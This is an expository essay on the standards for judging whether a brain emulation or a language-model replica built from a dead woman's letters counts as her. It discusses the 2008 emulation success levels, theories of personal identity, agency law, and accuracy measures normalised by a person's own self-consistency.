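# Fidelity standards for counting a brain emulation or data-built replica as a particular person

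## What is being judged, and what "counting as the person" can mean

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of one particular brain, based on a scan of it. A data-built replica is software that acts like one particular person, based on what that person wrote, said and answered, without access to the brain. Suppose a woman has died and one of each exists. Technicians built the emulation from a scan of her brain made after her death. A company built the replica by training a language model on forty years of her letters and a box of recordings. Both talk as she did and use her name. Both are candidates for being her, the original, and somebody has to judge whether either counts as her. The judge might be her daughter, a court, or the AI system that used to manage her affairs and now receives instructions from both candidates.

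People already use software of the second kind. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) mentions widely reported cases of bereaved people using a service called Project December to talk with a model trained on a dead person's texts. It also mentions HereAfter AI, a commercial product that lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), such software is built from whatever data people leave behind, such as social media posts, emails, text messages, photographs, videos and voice recordings.

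The first kind is much further off. A brain works largely through cells called neurons, which pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons and synapses in a nervous system. To make one, researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image every section, and trace each cell from one image to the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete connectomes only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 identified cells in it. Even a complete map would leave work to do, because electron microscopy, the usual imaging method, captures little of the chemistry that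 determines how strongly each synapse acts.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. It writes by predicting one token after another. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of turning such a model into a particular person. The simplest is to put material about her into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers; one research team used two hours of interview transcript. With retrieval, the software searches a store of her letters for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on her own words, which changes the model itself. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) explains that a fine-tuned model still keeps the general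 statistical picture of human language that it had before. So most of what the company's replica contains is about people in general, and the letters make it more like her.

### Same answers and same workings

The vocabulary for distinguishing the two candidates comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology that is still the field's reference point. It takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means running one machine's low-level functions inside another program. As the roadmap uses the terms, a simulation only has to copy what a system visibly does, while an emulation also has to copy the internal chain of causes that produces this behavior, described at whatever level of detail suits the purpose.

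A footnote in the roadmap puts this in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t. For a brain, that is everything about its neurons and synapses that matters at the chosen level of detail. Inputs I arrive from the senses, a rule f turns the present state and the inputs into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into outputs O, such as speech:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

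A second system has its own state X and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same series of inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation if its dynamics also match, meaning that F = f "up to a bijective transformation" (a one-to-one relabelling) of X. A number in a computer's memory may therefore stand for a voltage in a cell, as long as the number changes as the voltage would have. The condition also rules out a system that has the wrong dynamics but could still give the right outputs through a cleverly chosen G.

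The footnote's wording requires matching outputs, but its inequality, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, limits the gap between the two *states*. This difference hardly matters for a scanned brain, but it matters a good deal for a language model, because nobody knows how to subtract a language model's internal state from a brain's. If the inequality is taken literally, the replica would not even qualify as a simulation. The wording is the better guide here, so a simulation only has to match outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that no chaotic system can meet the strict definition, since small initial differences grow until the two systems diverge, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

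A multiplication table printed on a card shows why F matters. Up to twelve times twelve, the card gives the same answers as a pocket calculator, so no test of answers within that range can tell them apart. But only the calculator can answer thirteen times seven.

Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point about persons, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may reproduce the diarist's style and expressed views very convincingly. But they argue that if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would reach the memory trace itself or report that there was none. They reason that a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of the writer's brain. That claim depends on estimates of how much data a person leaves behind.

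This example is an illustration, not an experiment. A builder can instruct a language model to admit ignorance whenever the documents don't cover something. The replica would then report gaps in its memory too, but they would be gaps in the diary, and the woman might have remembered those things perfectly well. People also invent memories. If she habitually embellished her childhood, a good emulation of her will do the same, and a judge who counts every false memory against a candidate will mark down the more faithful of the two. The example does show that a simulation is most likely to go wrong on matters its sources don't cover, and a judge who asks only about what is in the letters will miss those errors.

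Calling a model an "emulation" also doesn't mean it is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions match the biological reference. A model can be built in the right way, with her connectome and realistic cells, and still be a poor likeness because the scan was bad. It might well do worse in conversation than the company's replica. So the judge has to determine separately what kind of model each candidate is and how accurate it is.

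### Resemblance and being the same person

Suppose now that the emulation is superb. It resembles her in every respect that anyone can check. Is it her?

Philosophers use "identical" in two senses, and the question of whether a replica is a particular person involves both. Things are qualitatively identical to the degree that they share properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry gives the example of a poodle and a Great Dane, which share the property of being dogs, and two poodles, which share more. Numerical identity is the relation each thing has only to itself, and it has no degrees. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the two senses by imagining a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin has all his qualities and, Chalmers thinks, the same conscious states. Yet Chalmers would survive if the twin were killed, and he would die if he himself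 were killed, even if the twin lived on.

Fidelity measures resemblance, but theories of personal identity disagree about how far resemblance settles numerical identity, and no test of a candidate will resolve that disagreement. Psychological-continuity theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry reports as the majority view since the early twentieth century, hold that a person goes where her memories, beliefs and preferences go, provided that the later states come from the earlier ones by the right sort of causal chain. Fidelity matters a great deal on these theories, though their defenders dispute whether copying a brain's contents is the right sort of chain. Biological theories require the survival of the brain or the organism, so neither an emulation nor a data-built replica could be the original person, however faithful it was. Closest-continuer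 theories identify the person with whichever later thing is most closely related to the original, subject to constraints, so the emulation's claim might depend on whether the original brain was still alive. Other philosophers hold that no such relation guarantees survival. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person could be uploaded only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel that exists in many copies, and that the leading theories rule this out. Chalmers leans towards optimism but is "genuinely unsure". He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a related case, in which a machine destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, and 31% accepted or leaned towards calling it death.

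If an emulation of a woman runs on two computers, the copies are plainly distinct after an hour of different conversations. They cannot both be numerically identical to her, because things identical to the same thing are identical to each other. One can say that neither copy is her, that she was two people all along, or, with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that identity was never what mattered and she has what matters in survival twice over. We cannot use a fidelity score to choose among these answers, because both copies have the same score.

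Fidelity is weaker evidence of identity than fingerprints are. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that the accused is the burglar because strangers so rarely share them, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, being that man does not consist in having those fingerprints. If anyone can duplicate the software, a close match gives no similar assurance that the candidate is her, since other copies would match equally well.

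Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, gives a reason for caution before concluding that being a particular person consists only in being treated by everyone as that person. Before modern genetics, a thoughtful person might have said that in some societies, being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being treated as the father. The discovery of DNA's role then added a further fact, which many people, and the law in many places, consider relevant. Kent does not predict a similar discovery about personal identity, but he thinks it is not ridiculous to imagine one.

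### What the verdict is for

A judge often doesn't need to settle any of this, because people want a candidate to count as the dead woman for different reasons. Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, makes the general point that responsibility, compensation and self-concern may each relate to identity in a different way. Four uses of the judgment matter most in her case, and their requirements are very different.

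Someone may want the candidate to do the person's job. At one of the nine success levels in the 2008 roadmap, an emulation can perform the tasks of some normally human role and other people accept it in that role. Iglesias and colleagues describe a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who fine-tunes a model on all her writing, including the first 80% of her last book, and leaves a detailed outline of the rest for her spouse to run through the model after her death. They argue that if she would have endorsed the result, she has in a sense finished the novel, even though the model intended nothing by it. The replica needs her prose and her plan for this, but not memories of her childhood, and a gifted friend with the same outline might have been able to finish the book too.

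Relatives and doctors more often want to know what she would have wanted. They already face that question whenever a patient can no longer decide, and the principle that usually guides them is substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that others should decide accordingly. An early proposal was to predict the answer from surveys of people with similar demographic features. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect the patient, because it would not rest on her own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, therefore defend a language model fine-tuned on the individual. They report that another team's prototype, which used somewhat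 different methods, reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, on a par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. The critics want a correct answer that is based on the patient's own values, which is close to asking for more than a simulation. Still, a predictor of this kind only provides evidence of her wishes. It can be useful without being her, and a doctor who has other evidence can overrule it.

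The person herself, while alive, may have wanted to survive as the candidate. Whether she would depends on the earlier questions about identity and also on consciousness, because if there is nothing it is like to be the candidate then, as Chalmers says, she arguably does not exist at all. Iglesias and colleagues assume that current language models have no subjective experience, and conclude that a replica could further a person's legacy and some of her relationships but probably not her wish to go on experiencing things. They also describe two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which the duplicate is conscious and biological. In the first, a soldier bound for certain death can send his duplicate instead, and McMahan thinks most people would. In the second, an official with a minute left before a missile strikes can have a duplicate made far away, and McMahan thinks most people would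 rather leave a duplicate than nothing. If he is right, people facing death seem to value a perfect duplicate, but less than their own survival.

The remaining use concerns the AI system that managed the dead woman's affairs and is now taking calls from her stand-ins. In law, the principal is the person for whom an agent acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which the principal assents to the agent's acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents to do so. AI developers use the word more loosely. Anthropic, in the constitution for its Claude models, applies it to the company itself, to the operators who build products on the models, and to end users. Wellyanto and colleagues call such an assistant "personalized", meaning a tool fitted to its user, and a replica "personal", meaning a stand-in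 for the user herself.

A principal has control that a witness lacks. She can change her mind, cancel an earlier order, or dismiss the agent without giving a reason. If the assistant accepts the replica as its principal, an error in the replica becomes an order rather than a bad forecast that somebody can weigh. Ordinary agency law offers little support for treating the replica as the principal. Under the California statute that FindLaw reproduces, current to January 2026, the principal's death ends the agent's power unless that power is "coupled with an interest" in the subject of the agency. By that rule, a candidate that is only very like her has no authority to pass on, because the woman who gave the assistant its powers is dead. A candidate that really was her might have kept that authority, so the outcome depends on whether it is her, which fidelity leaves open. She might also have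 named the candidate in advance, much as people name an executor in a will. Its standing would then come from that appointment, and its likeness to her would matter only as far as she had made it a condition.

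## Choosing a standard: the success levels of the 2008 roadmap

If the dead woman had made likeness a condition of the candidate's appointment, she would have had to specify how much likeness and in what respects. The nine success levels in the 2008 roadmap help with this. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote them to help research planners measure their progress, not for courts or relatives. But the levels range from an inventory of brain parts to survival as the same person, so a judge can use them to identify which claim about a candidate is in dispute.

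### The nine levels

| Level | Criterion | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all the objects in a brain at a chosen size, with their properties and interactions | The structure, chemistry and dynamics in the list are accurate down to that size |
| 1b. Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution scan of a whole brain | The scan holds enough information to work out function from structure |
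| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined into one map of the brain's low-level objects | Every object in the scan has one counterpart in the model |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | The running model produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species | States such as slow-wave sleep or waking appear, and the small-scale causes behind them are of the right kind |
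| 4. Species-generic brain emulation | The model has the full range of human behavior and learning capacity | It responds appropriately, adapts over the long term and can learn whatever people can learn |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | The model's activity is characteristic of one particular brain | Its internal and outward responses are correct, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills |
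| 6a. Social role-fit emulation, or person emulation | The model can fill some human social role, and other people accept it there | It does all the tasks of the role; in the limiting case, people who know the original cannot tell the two apart |
| 6b. Mind emulation | The model has subjective experiences of the kind the original brain would have had | It is truly conscious in the way a normal human being is |
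| 6c. Personal identity emulation | The model is a continuation of the original mind, either as the same person or as a surviving continuer | The original would be rational to care about its future as her own |

Levels 1a, 1b and 2 do not include a running model. Sandberg and Bostrom say that these levels are not, properly speaking, successful emulation, though each would be a useful milestone. If the technicians have finished scanning the woman's brain and done nothing else, they have reached level 1b and there is no candidate to judge. The first working model comes at level 3. A model that enters slow-wave sleep and wakes up again would meet much of the criterion for that level, even if it never spoke.

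For levels 6b and 6c, the right-hand column does little more than restate the criterion. Sandberg and Bostrom name no observation that would distinguish a conscious emulation from an unconscious one, or a surviving person from a very good copy.

### From a human brain to her brain

A model at level 4 thinks, speaks and learns like a human being, but it need not resemble anyone in particular. Level 5 requires it to resemble the person whose brain was scanned. Scanning that person's brain does not guarantee level 5, because every scan has gaps that builders have to fill with information from other sources.

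The obvious source is general knowledge of brains. In many small animals, researchers can find the same neuron in one individual after another, so they can pool data from several animals to build one model. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to stop working in larger brains, where builders will probably have to treat every neuron as unique. They also suggest that repeating wiring patterns could help software interpret unclear images by ruling out connections that brains don't normally make. But they warn that departures from those patterns may matter especially for emulating a particular person, since they can be what makes that person distinctive. Software that "corrects" an odd connection to the usual one might therefore produce a tidier model that is less like the person. If it does this often enough, the result is a plausible human being but not a copy of that person. *Superintelligence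 Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book on advanced AI, describes low-fidelity emulations that fail in this way.

The roadmap's best suggestion for telling an emulation of an individual from a generic one is to train a snail or insect before scanning it, then check whether the emulation gives the trained response. An untrained animal of the same species wouldn't give that response, so a generic model should fail. The human equivalent is a question about something that happened to the person, or a task in which the person had unusual skill. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose tests of both kinds. A test of general intelligence would do little to show whether a candidate has got past level 4.

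The same paper offers two possible baselines for the fidelity of an emulation's behavior, the original individual and "stereotyped brains". A judge who sees a high fidelity score should ask which baseline was used, because a close match to a stereotyped brain is evidence for level 4 only.

Level 5 is vague where someone judging an emulation would want it to be exact. It calls for "most" memories and skills but doesn't weight them by importance, so an emulation that had lost the person's first language but kept ten thousand telephone numbers might pass a simple count. The roadmap also says that a level 5 emulation should be more similar to the original brain than any other brain is. This criterion ranks the emulation against other brains without setting a minimum level of similarity.

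Treating level 5 as a step above level 4 also creates a problem. Linssen and Koene point out that one should expect an emulation of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia too. Similarly, if the woman had advanced dementia when she died, a faithful emulation of her brain at death would have lost much of its capacity to learn, so it would fail level 4 because it was faithful. Sandberg and Bostrom avoid the difficulty by restricting level 5 to a "fully functioning" brain. A judge can't always do that, and may have to ask which period of her life the candidate is supposed to match.

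### Passing for her

Level 6a covers a very wide range. At the low end, the role is an ordinary job, such as translating tax forms. A level 4 emulation that had learned the trade could fill it, and nobody would care whose brain the emulation came from.

At the high end, the emulation fills the role of one particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised version of the Turing test for this case. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the personalised version, the judges already know the person, and the emulation passes if they can't tell whether a response came from her or from it.

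The personalised test for level 6a examines only responses, while level 5 also requires correct internal activity. Level 6a is therefore not necessarily harder than level 5, despite its higher number, and passing it doesn't show that a candidate has reached level 5. A candidate with entirely the wrong workings could pass, and one with the right workings could fail, for example because its simulated voice was poor. Changes after the upload could also make a faithful emulation fail. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and goals, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload. A daughter who meets a faithful emulation a year later might say that this isn't her mother, as people sometimes say of living relatives who have come back from a war.

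Level 6a also depends on whether other people accept the candidate, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that it involves socio-economic criteria. If a bank refuses to deal with software, the candidate can't take over the role of account holder, however good it is. If the bank later changed its policy, the candidate would meet the criterion without having changed. Level 6a is therefore a poor measure of fidelity on its own.

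Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "person emulation" in two ways. In the body of the roadmap, it means a mind emulation of a particular mind, and a mind emulation has to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", which means conscious experience. In their table, it is an alternative name for level 6a, which doesn't require experience. A company could therefore truthfully announce a level 6a "person emulation" while its customers understood the term to mean that the emulation was conscious.

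### Why the authors stopped at level 5

Sandberg and Bostrom include levels 6a, 6b and 6c for completeness but mainly examine levels 1 to 5. They regard the three highest criteria as poorly understood and hard to measure. The 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap also avoided theory of mind, identity and ethics, because the organisers thought those discussions would go better once people understood more about the brain.

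A later group's experience suggests that the 2008 roadmap was right about the difficulty. Carboncopies, a nonprofit foundation started by the neuroscientist Randal Koene, set out to write explicit success criteria for an updated roadmap. The project grew to include a comparative review of theories of consciousness and a long exploration of personal identity.

Sandberg and Bostrom also leave open how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, and how far a model that meets levels 4 and 5 would automatically meet them. They claim only that if mental facts depend entirely on physical facts (in philosophical terms, "supervene" on them), a level 3 emulation at fine enough resolution would also meet some or all of the other levels. A simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough. An exact material copy of the brain appears to meet every criterion, "possibly excepting" 6c. Asimov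 Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives a more practical reason for leaving the matter open, which is that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness.

According to the 2008 roadmap, levels up to and including 6a do not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. This is because their criteria concern structure, activity, behavior and other people's acceptance, which people can observe. They do depend on scientific assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, or at least any uncomputable part must make no difference to behavior, and there must be some level of detail below which nothing further matters. If one of these assumptions is false, the emulation should go wrong in ways its builders can find.

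Level 6b also requires what philosophers call multiple realizability, which means that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. In an interview published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Koene supports this idea by pointing out that after some kinds of brain damage, another part of the brain can take over the lost function. This is rather weak evidence, since both parts consist of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive. It would persuade someone who had predicted that an unconscious machine could never behave like a person, but it should not persuade someone who holds that a digital emulation would do and say everything a person does without feeling anything, because that person would expect the same success.

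*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* explains what such a sceptic might be asking for. Its author defines a simulation as a system whose measurable properties map onto the mathematical states of a model. A duplicate must also have the same relevant physical properties as the original and be governed by the same relevant causal processes. A computer model of a forest fire may be a grid of numbers in which 1 stands for a tree and 2 for a burning tree. The 2s spread as a fire would, but nothing gets hot. By this definition, an emulation on an ordinary computer is only a simulation, even if it reproduces every step of the brain's dynamics. The author thinks that certain analog chips, whose parts change their conductivity as current flows through them, could duplicate neural structures as simple models describe them. If consciousness requires duplication, the woman's emulation might fail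 level 6b on one machine and have a better claim to meet it on another, even if it said the same things on both.

As for level 6c, Koene (2006) asks whether a person whose brain had been replaced by prosthetics amounting to a whole brain emulation could tell us if personal identity had survived. An emulation with all of that person's memories would presumably remember being that person and say so, even if it was not.

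### Koene's objection

Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the 2007 workshop that led to the document. In the MIRI interview, he says those involved largely agree that it was not a roadmap, because it laid out no concrete plan. His main criticism is that it deals almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and doesn't explicitly address "system identification".

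System identification means working out what an unknown device does by studying its inputs and outputs. One picks a piece of the brain, decides which signals crossing its boundary matter, records them, and looks for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. With an unknown computer chip, one would record whether voltages were above or below a threshold and ignore the heat. Koene's example from neuroscience is Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories. Berger used Volterra expansions, which are formulas that predict a system's present output from weighted combinations of its past inputs. Choosing the signals is the step that matters for a standard because, as Koene says, it immediately raises the question of what a satisfactory emulation would be.

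In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge the problem of deducing function from scan data. They list "function deduction" as a milestone, which requires showing that researchers can deduce all the relevant functional properties from scans, and they name the same question among their main uncertainties. They call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting scans. To test methods for doing this, they propose generating artificial brain data whose true structure is known, and they cite Koene's own software for the purpose.

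The objection is stronger against the success levels. Level 5 requires "correct internal and behaviour responses", but a brain has countless internal responses and no model will get all of them right. Sandberg and Bostrom recognise that deciding which properties are relevant is crucial, and say it depends on the success criterion. That helps little when the criterion itself is that the responses be correct. Someone must first choose which responses to count, and the roadmap leaves that choice to the reader.

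The problem is worse for the dead woman, because nobody can now record from her brain. Koene explains that without recordings of brain activity, builders have to take a model's functional parameters from libraries of correlations between structure and function. Such libraries would come from other brains. The emulation might therefore have her wiring but give many synapses the strength and timing typical of synapses of that shape. That moves it from level 5 towards level 4, and a perfect map of her connections would not reveal the difference.

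Later work has mostly supported him. Zanichelli and colleagues report that inferring function directly from structure is still an unsolved problem. They add that even recordings of a living brain often fail to determine a model's parameters uniquely, so researchers also need to disturb particular neurons and observe the effects. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, now calls this the "functionalization problem" and says its solution depends on what the emulation is for.

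Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* takes up the idea of artificial data because no real brain is fully known in both structure and function, so there is nothing to check a reconstruction against. The foundation generates virtual brain tissue whose workings it knows, gives contestants only the kind of data a scan would yield, and compares their reconstructions with the original tissue. One practice circuit has five main neurons and two inhibitory ones, and its output fires when either of two inputs fires but not when both do. Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* puts preserved function first in the scoring. Similarity of wiring is measured separately, with a list of the changes needed to turn the contestant's circuit into the true one.

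A judge could reasonably ask whether the technicians' method has passed tests like these, and distrust it if it failed on seven neurons. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because the organisers admit they don't know what code real neurons use and that some of their assumptions about it are almost certainly wrong. A method might therefore succeed on their tissue and misread hers.

### What the 2025 report changed

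The 2008 list mixes what a model is made of with what it can do. Zanichelli and colleagues separate the two. They keep the older definitions of simulation and emulation and introduce a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have for them to call it an emulation. They set requirements for seven properties: accuracy of the wiring, percentage of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity (how far connections can change), detail within each neuron, neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond), and time resolution. Each property has its own scale. The wiring scale, for example, runs from random or artificial connections, through statistical rules, to a complete connectome with verified synapses.

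The roadmap also requires a "whole brain" model to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so a model could leave out more than eight billion, and the roadmap doesn't specify which ones. A model without a hippocampus could still qualify, although a person without one would be unable to form new memories of events.

A model that meets the minimum is an emulation, but not necessarily a faithful one. The 2008 levels let someone skip from "we scanned her brain" to "this is her brain running". The newer scheme makes that harder, because a judge has to check how the candidate is built against the seven properties and then measure its accuracy.

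A separate scale covers observable outputs, and it applies to simulations as well as emulations. It has four parts:

- *Behavior complexity* rises from none, through simple responses to stimuli, to complex behaviors.
- *Personality-defining characteristics* rise from none, through basic and then scattered traits, to a complete profile.
- *Behavior in familiar and unfamiliar situations* starts with a limited range of situations like those the model was fitted to. It then covers all such situations, and finally new ones.
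- *Learning horizon* is the period over which the model learns: not at all, for seconds, for days or for years.

The entries on unfamiliar situations and learning are improvements for anyone judging a person, because a judge using the level 5 criterion might check only a list of old memories. A living woman would have met new situations and kept learning from them for years. A candidate that can't do this will fall further behind her over time, even if it matched her perfectly on the first day.

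A judge can use the entry on personality to assess how complete a model's personality is, but not whether it is the original person's. A level 4 emulation with a rich and consistent character of its own could reach the top of that scale. Zanichelli and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they state in their preface that they do not address consciousness or personality preservation. The judge therefore needs another way to tell whose personality the model has.

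Linssen and Koene come closer by proposing to give the original and the emulation the same battery of standardised tests and compare their score profiles. But they acknowledge that there is no canonical battery and that it is unclear which scores would be adequate. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient for assessing fidelity.

No human emulation exists to test these standards on, so the only candidate a judge could encounter this year is a data-built replica. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the same project, rates twelve landmark simulations and finds strong modelling of connectivity but limited checking of behavior. It describes emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, as possible within the decade.

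### Which level for which purpose

The replica fits awkwardly on a list drawn up for scanned brains. It doesn't meet levels 1a to 2, because it has no parts list, scan or database behind it. It can't reach level 3 or level 5, because both require the activity of a brain and the company never had access to hers. It meets part of level 4, since it converses much as people do, but it lacks the full range of human behavior and learning. Yet it could reach level 6a, since it might do her job and even pass a personalised Turing test. The level numbers are therefore not a score, because a replica can reach 6a without meeting any of the earlier levels, whereas the builders of an emulation from a scanned brain would probably have met them first.

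The replica may do very well on the 2025 output scale in situations like those in her letters. Its builders need the most evidence for how it does in unfamiliar situations. Its learning horizon is short unless they store its conversations or keep training it, in which case it will learn from conversations she never had.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Carboncopies' *Inverse Problem* gives the general rule that external observations are enough to build and check a model if the goal is purely behavioral, but if the goal includes experience, one must also examine internal structure and states. The table applies this rule to the four uses of the judgment in the woman's case. The 2008 levels describe emulations, so the last column covers the replica separately.

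| Purpose | Lowest level that could serve | Reason | Where a data-built replica stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing her job, such as finishing her novel | 6a, at its low end | Only the work and other people's acceptance of it matter. The job doesn't need her childhood memories or a conscious worker. | It could serve fully, if it writes well enough and follows her plan |
| Telling relatives and doctors what she would have wanted | 5 | A level 4 emulation shows what some human being would want. Her relatives need an answer that comes from her own values and memories. | It could serve as evidence without reaching level 5, if it predicts her choices better than a survey of similar people does |
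| Surviving as the candidate | 6c, and arguably 6b as well | Levels up to 6a concern structure, activity and behavior. A match in all of these leaves open whether anyone is there and whether it is her. | It has the weakest claim, since it has no causal link to her brain except through what she wrote and said |
| Giving orders as the principal of her AI system | 6c, if its authority rests on being her; otherwise whatever level she named when she appointed it | Likeness alone gives no authority. If she named no level, level 5 together with a passed personalised Turing test is a cautious minimum, because orders will concern situations she never discussed. | It could serve only by appointment, and it can't meet that cautious minimum because it can't reach level 5 |

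## Setting the margin of error: how much a person differs from himself or herself

Level 5 requires "correct" responses. If a judge takes that to mean responses identical to the woman's, every candidate will fail. She would have failed too, because anyone who answers the same hundred questions twice, two weeks apart, will change some of the answers. The judge therefore first needs to know how much her own answers varied, because a candidate can't fairly lose marks for differing from her by the same amount.

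### Noise in the brain

Even an exact copy of a person's brain would soon diverge from the original. Brains are noisy, since a synapse doesn't always pass on the signals it receives. They are probably chaotic as well, so small differences can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced decisions about sensations. If one neuron can do that, one synapse's failure might lead the copy to choose a different word, and after an hour the two would be having different conversations.

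Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires an emulation's error to be smaller than the brain's own noise. They call an emulation that meets it "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". The judge then has to decide whether the original person might have done what the emulation did, which is easier than deciding whether she would have.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, applies the idea to behavior by comparing it to weather and climate. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, but the climate is predictable. Brunet defines a person's climate as the probability of each response given her history and the situation. The definition has to include the situation because two people might each lose their temper once a week, one with her children and the other with shop assistants. Brunet concludes that comparing a clone's behavior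 with what the original did six months later is a category error. That seems too strong. A judge can learn very little from one such comparison, but if the original refused every invitation for six months and the replica accepted them all, something is wrong with the replica.

The noise standard can also miss small errors that tend to go the same way. Suppose a bathroom scale jitters by about half a kilo and reads 0.3 kilos too high on average. A single weighing won't reveal the fault, because the jitter is larger. Over a hundred weighings, the jitter in the average shrinks to about 0.05 kilos, and the fault is obvious. Likewise, an emulation that was always slightly more trusting than the woman it copied could stay within her normal variation on every decision and still give away her savings in a few years. So the judge should check the direction of the errors as well as their size.

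### Her own answers as the yardstick

For answers to questions, the equivalent of the brain's noise is the person's self-consistency, or how often she repeats her answers when asked again later. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later. The participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The changed answers may have been slips, responses to questions on which people had no settled view, or real changes of mind.

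Normalised accuracy accounts for a person's own inconsistency. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain in *Synthetic Personalities* that it is the replica's rate of agreement with the person divided by the person's rate of agreement with herself on the same items. A score of 1 means that the replica matches her as well as she matches herself.

In an invented example, a woman answered 100 questions while she was alive and gave the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. Her replica matches 70 of the original answers. Its normalised accuracy is 70/80 = 0.875, which a company could advertise as "87.5% of the way to being her".

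But suppose a model that knows only how women of her age and background usually answer matches 65. This score is the generic baseline. The model has never seen a line she wrote, and its normalised accuracy is already 65/80, or about 0.81. Only the 15 answers between 65 and 80 give the replica any room to show that it knows her in particular, and it has gained five of them:

(70 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 1/3

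The replica has therefore captured one third of what distinguishes her answers from other people's. Both figures are correct, but the first also includes everything she had in common with other people.

Real surveys have the same problem. In Park and colleagues' sample, choosing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. Dividing this by the participants' self-consistency gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 for a method that predicts the same answers for everyone. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study by Peng and colleagues in which replicas scored 0.748 when given a full profile of the person and 0.734 when given no profile.

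With only 100 questions, the five-answer gain may be luck. Suppose only the replica matched her on 15 questions, and only the baseline matched her on 10. If the two were equally good and chance decided those 25 questions, the replica would match her on 15 or more of them about one time in five. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, chance would produce such a lead only about once in a thousand times. A judge should be wary of any claim about individuality based on a short questionnaire.

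The choice of baseline matters too. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer of a set of social media posts. They compare it with answers drawn from the way people in general score, and with the same model without the posts. The model given the posts did not consistently beat these baselines. The models also did better on people with middling traits than on people at the extremes, so a good average can hide failures on the most unusual people. For the dead woman, the fairest baseline is the company's own language model, given her age, sex, occupation and religion but none of her letters. A replica that has learnt only that she was a retired Catholic schoolteacher will beat a baseline drawn from the whole population, but not this one.

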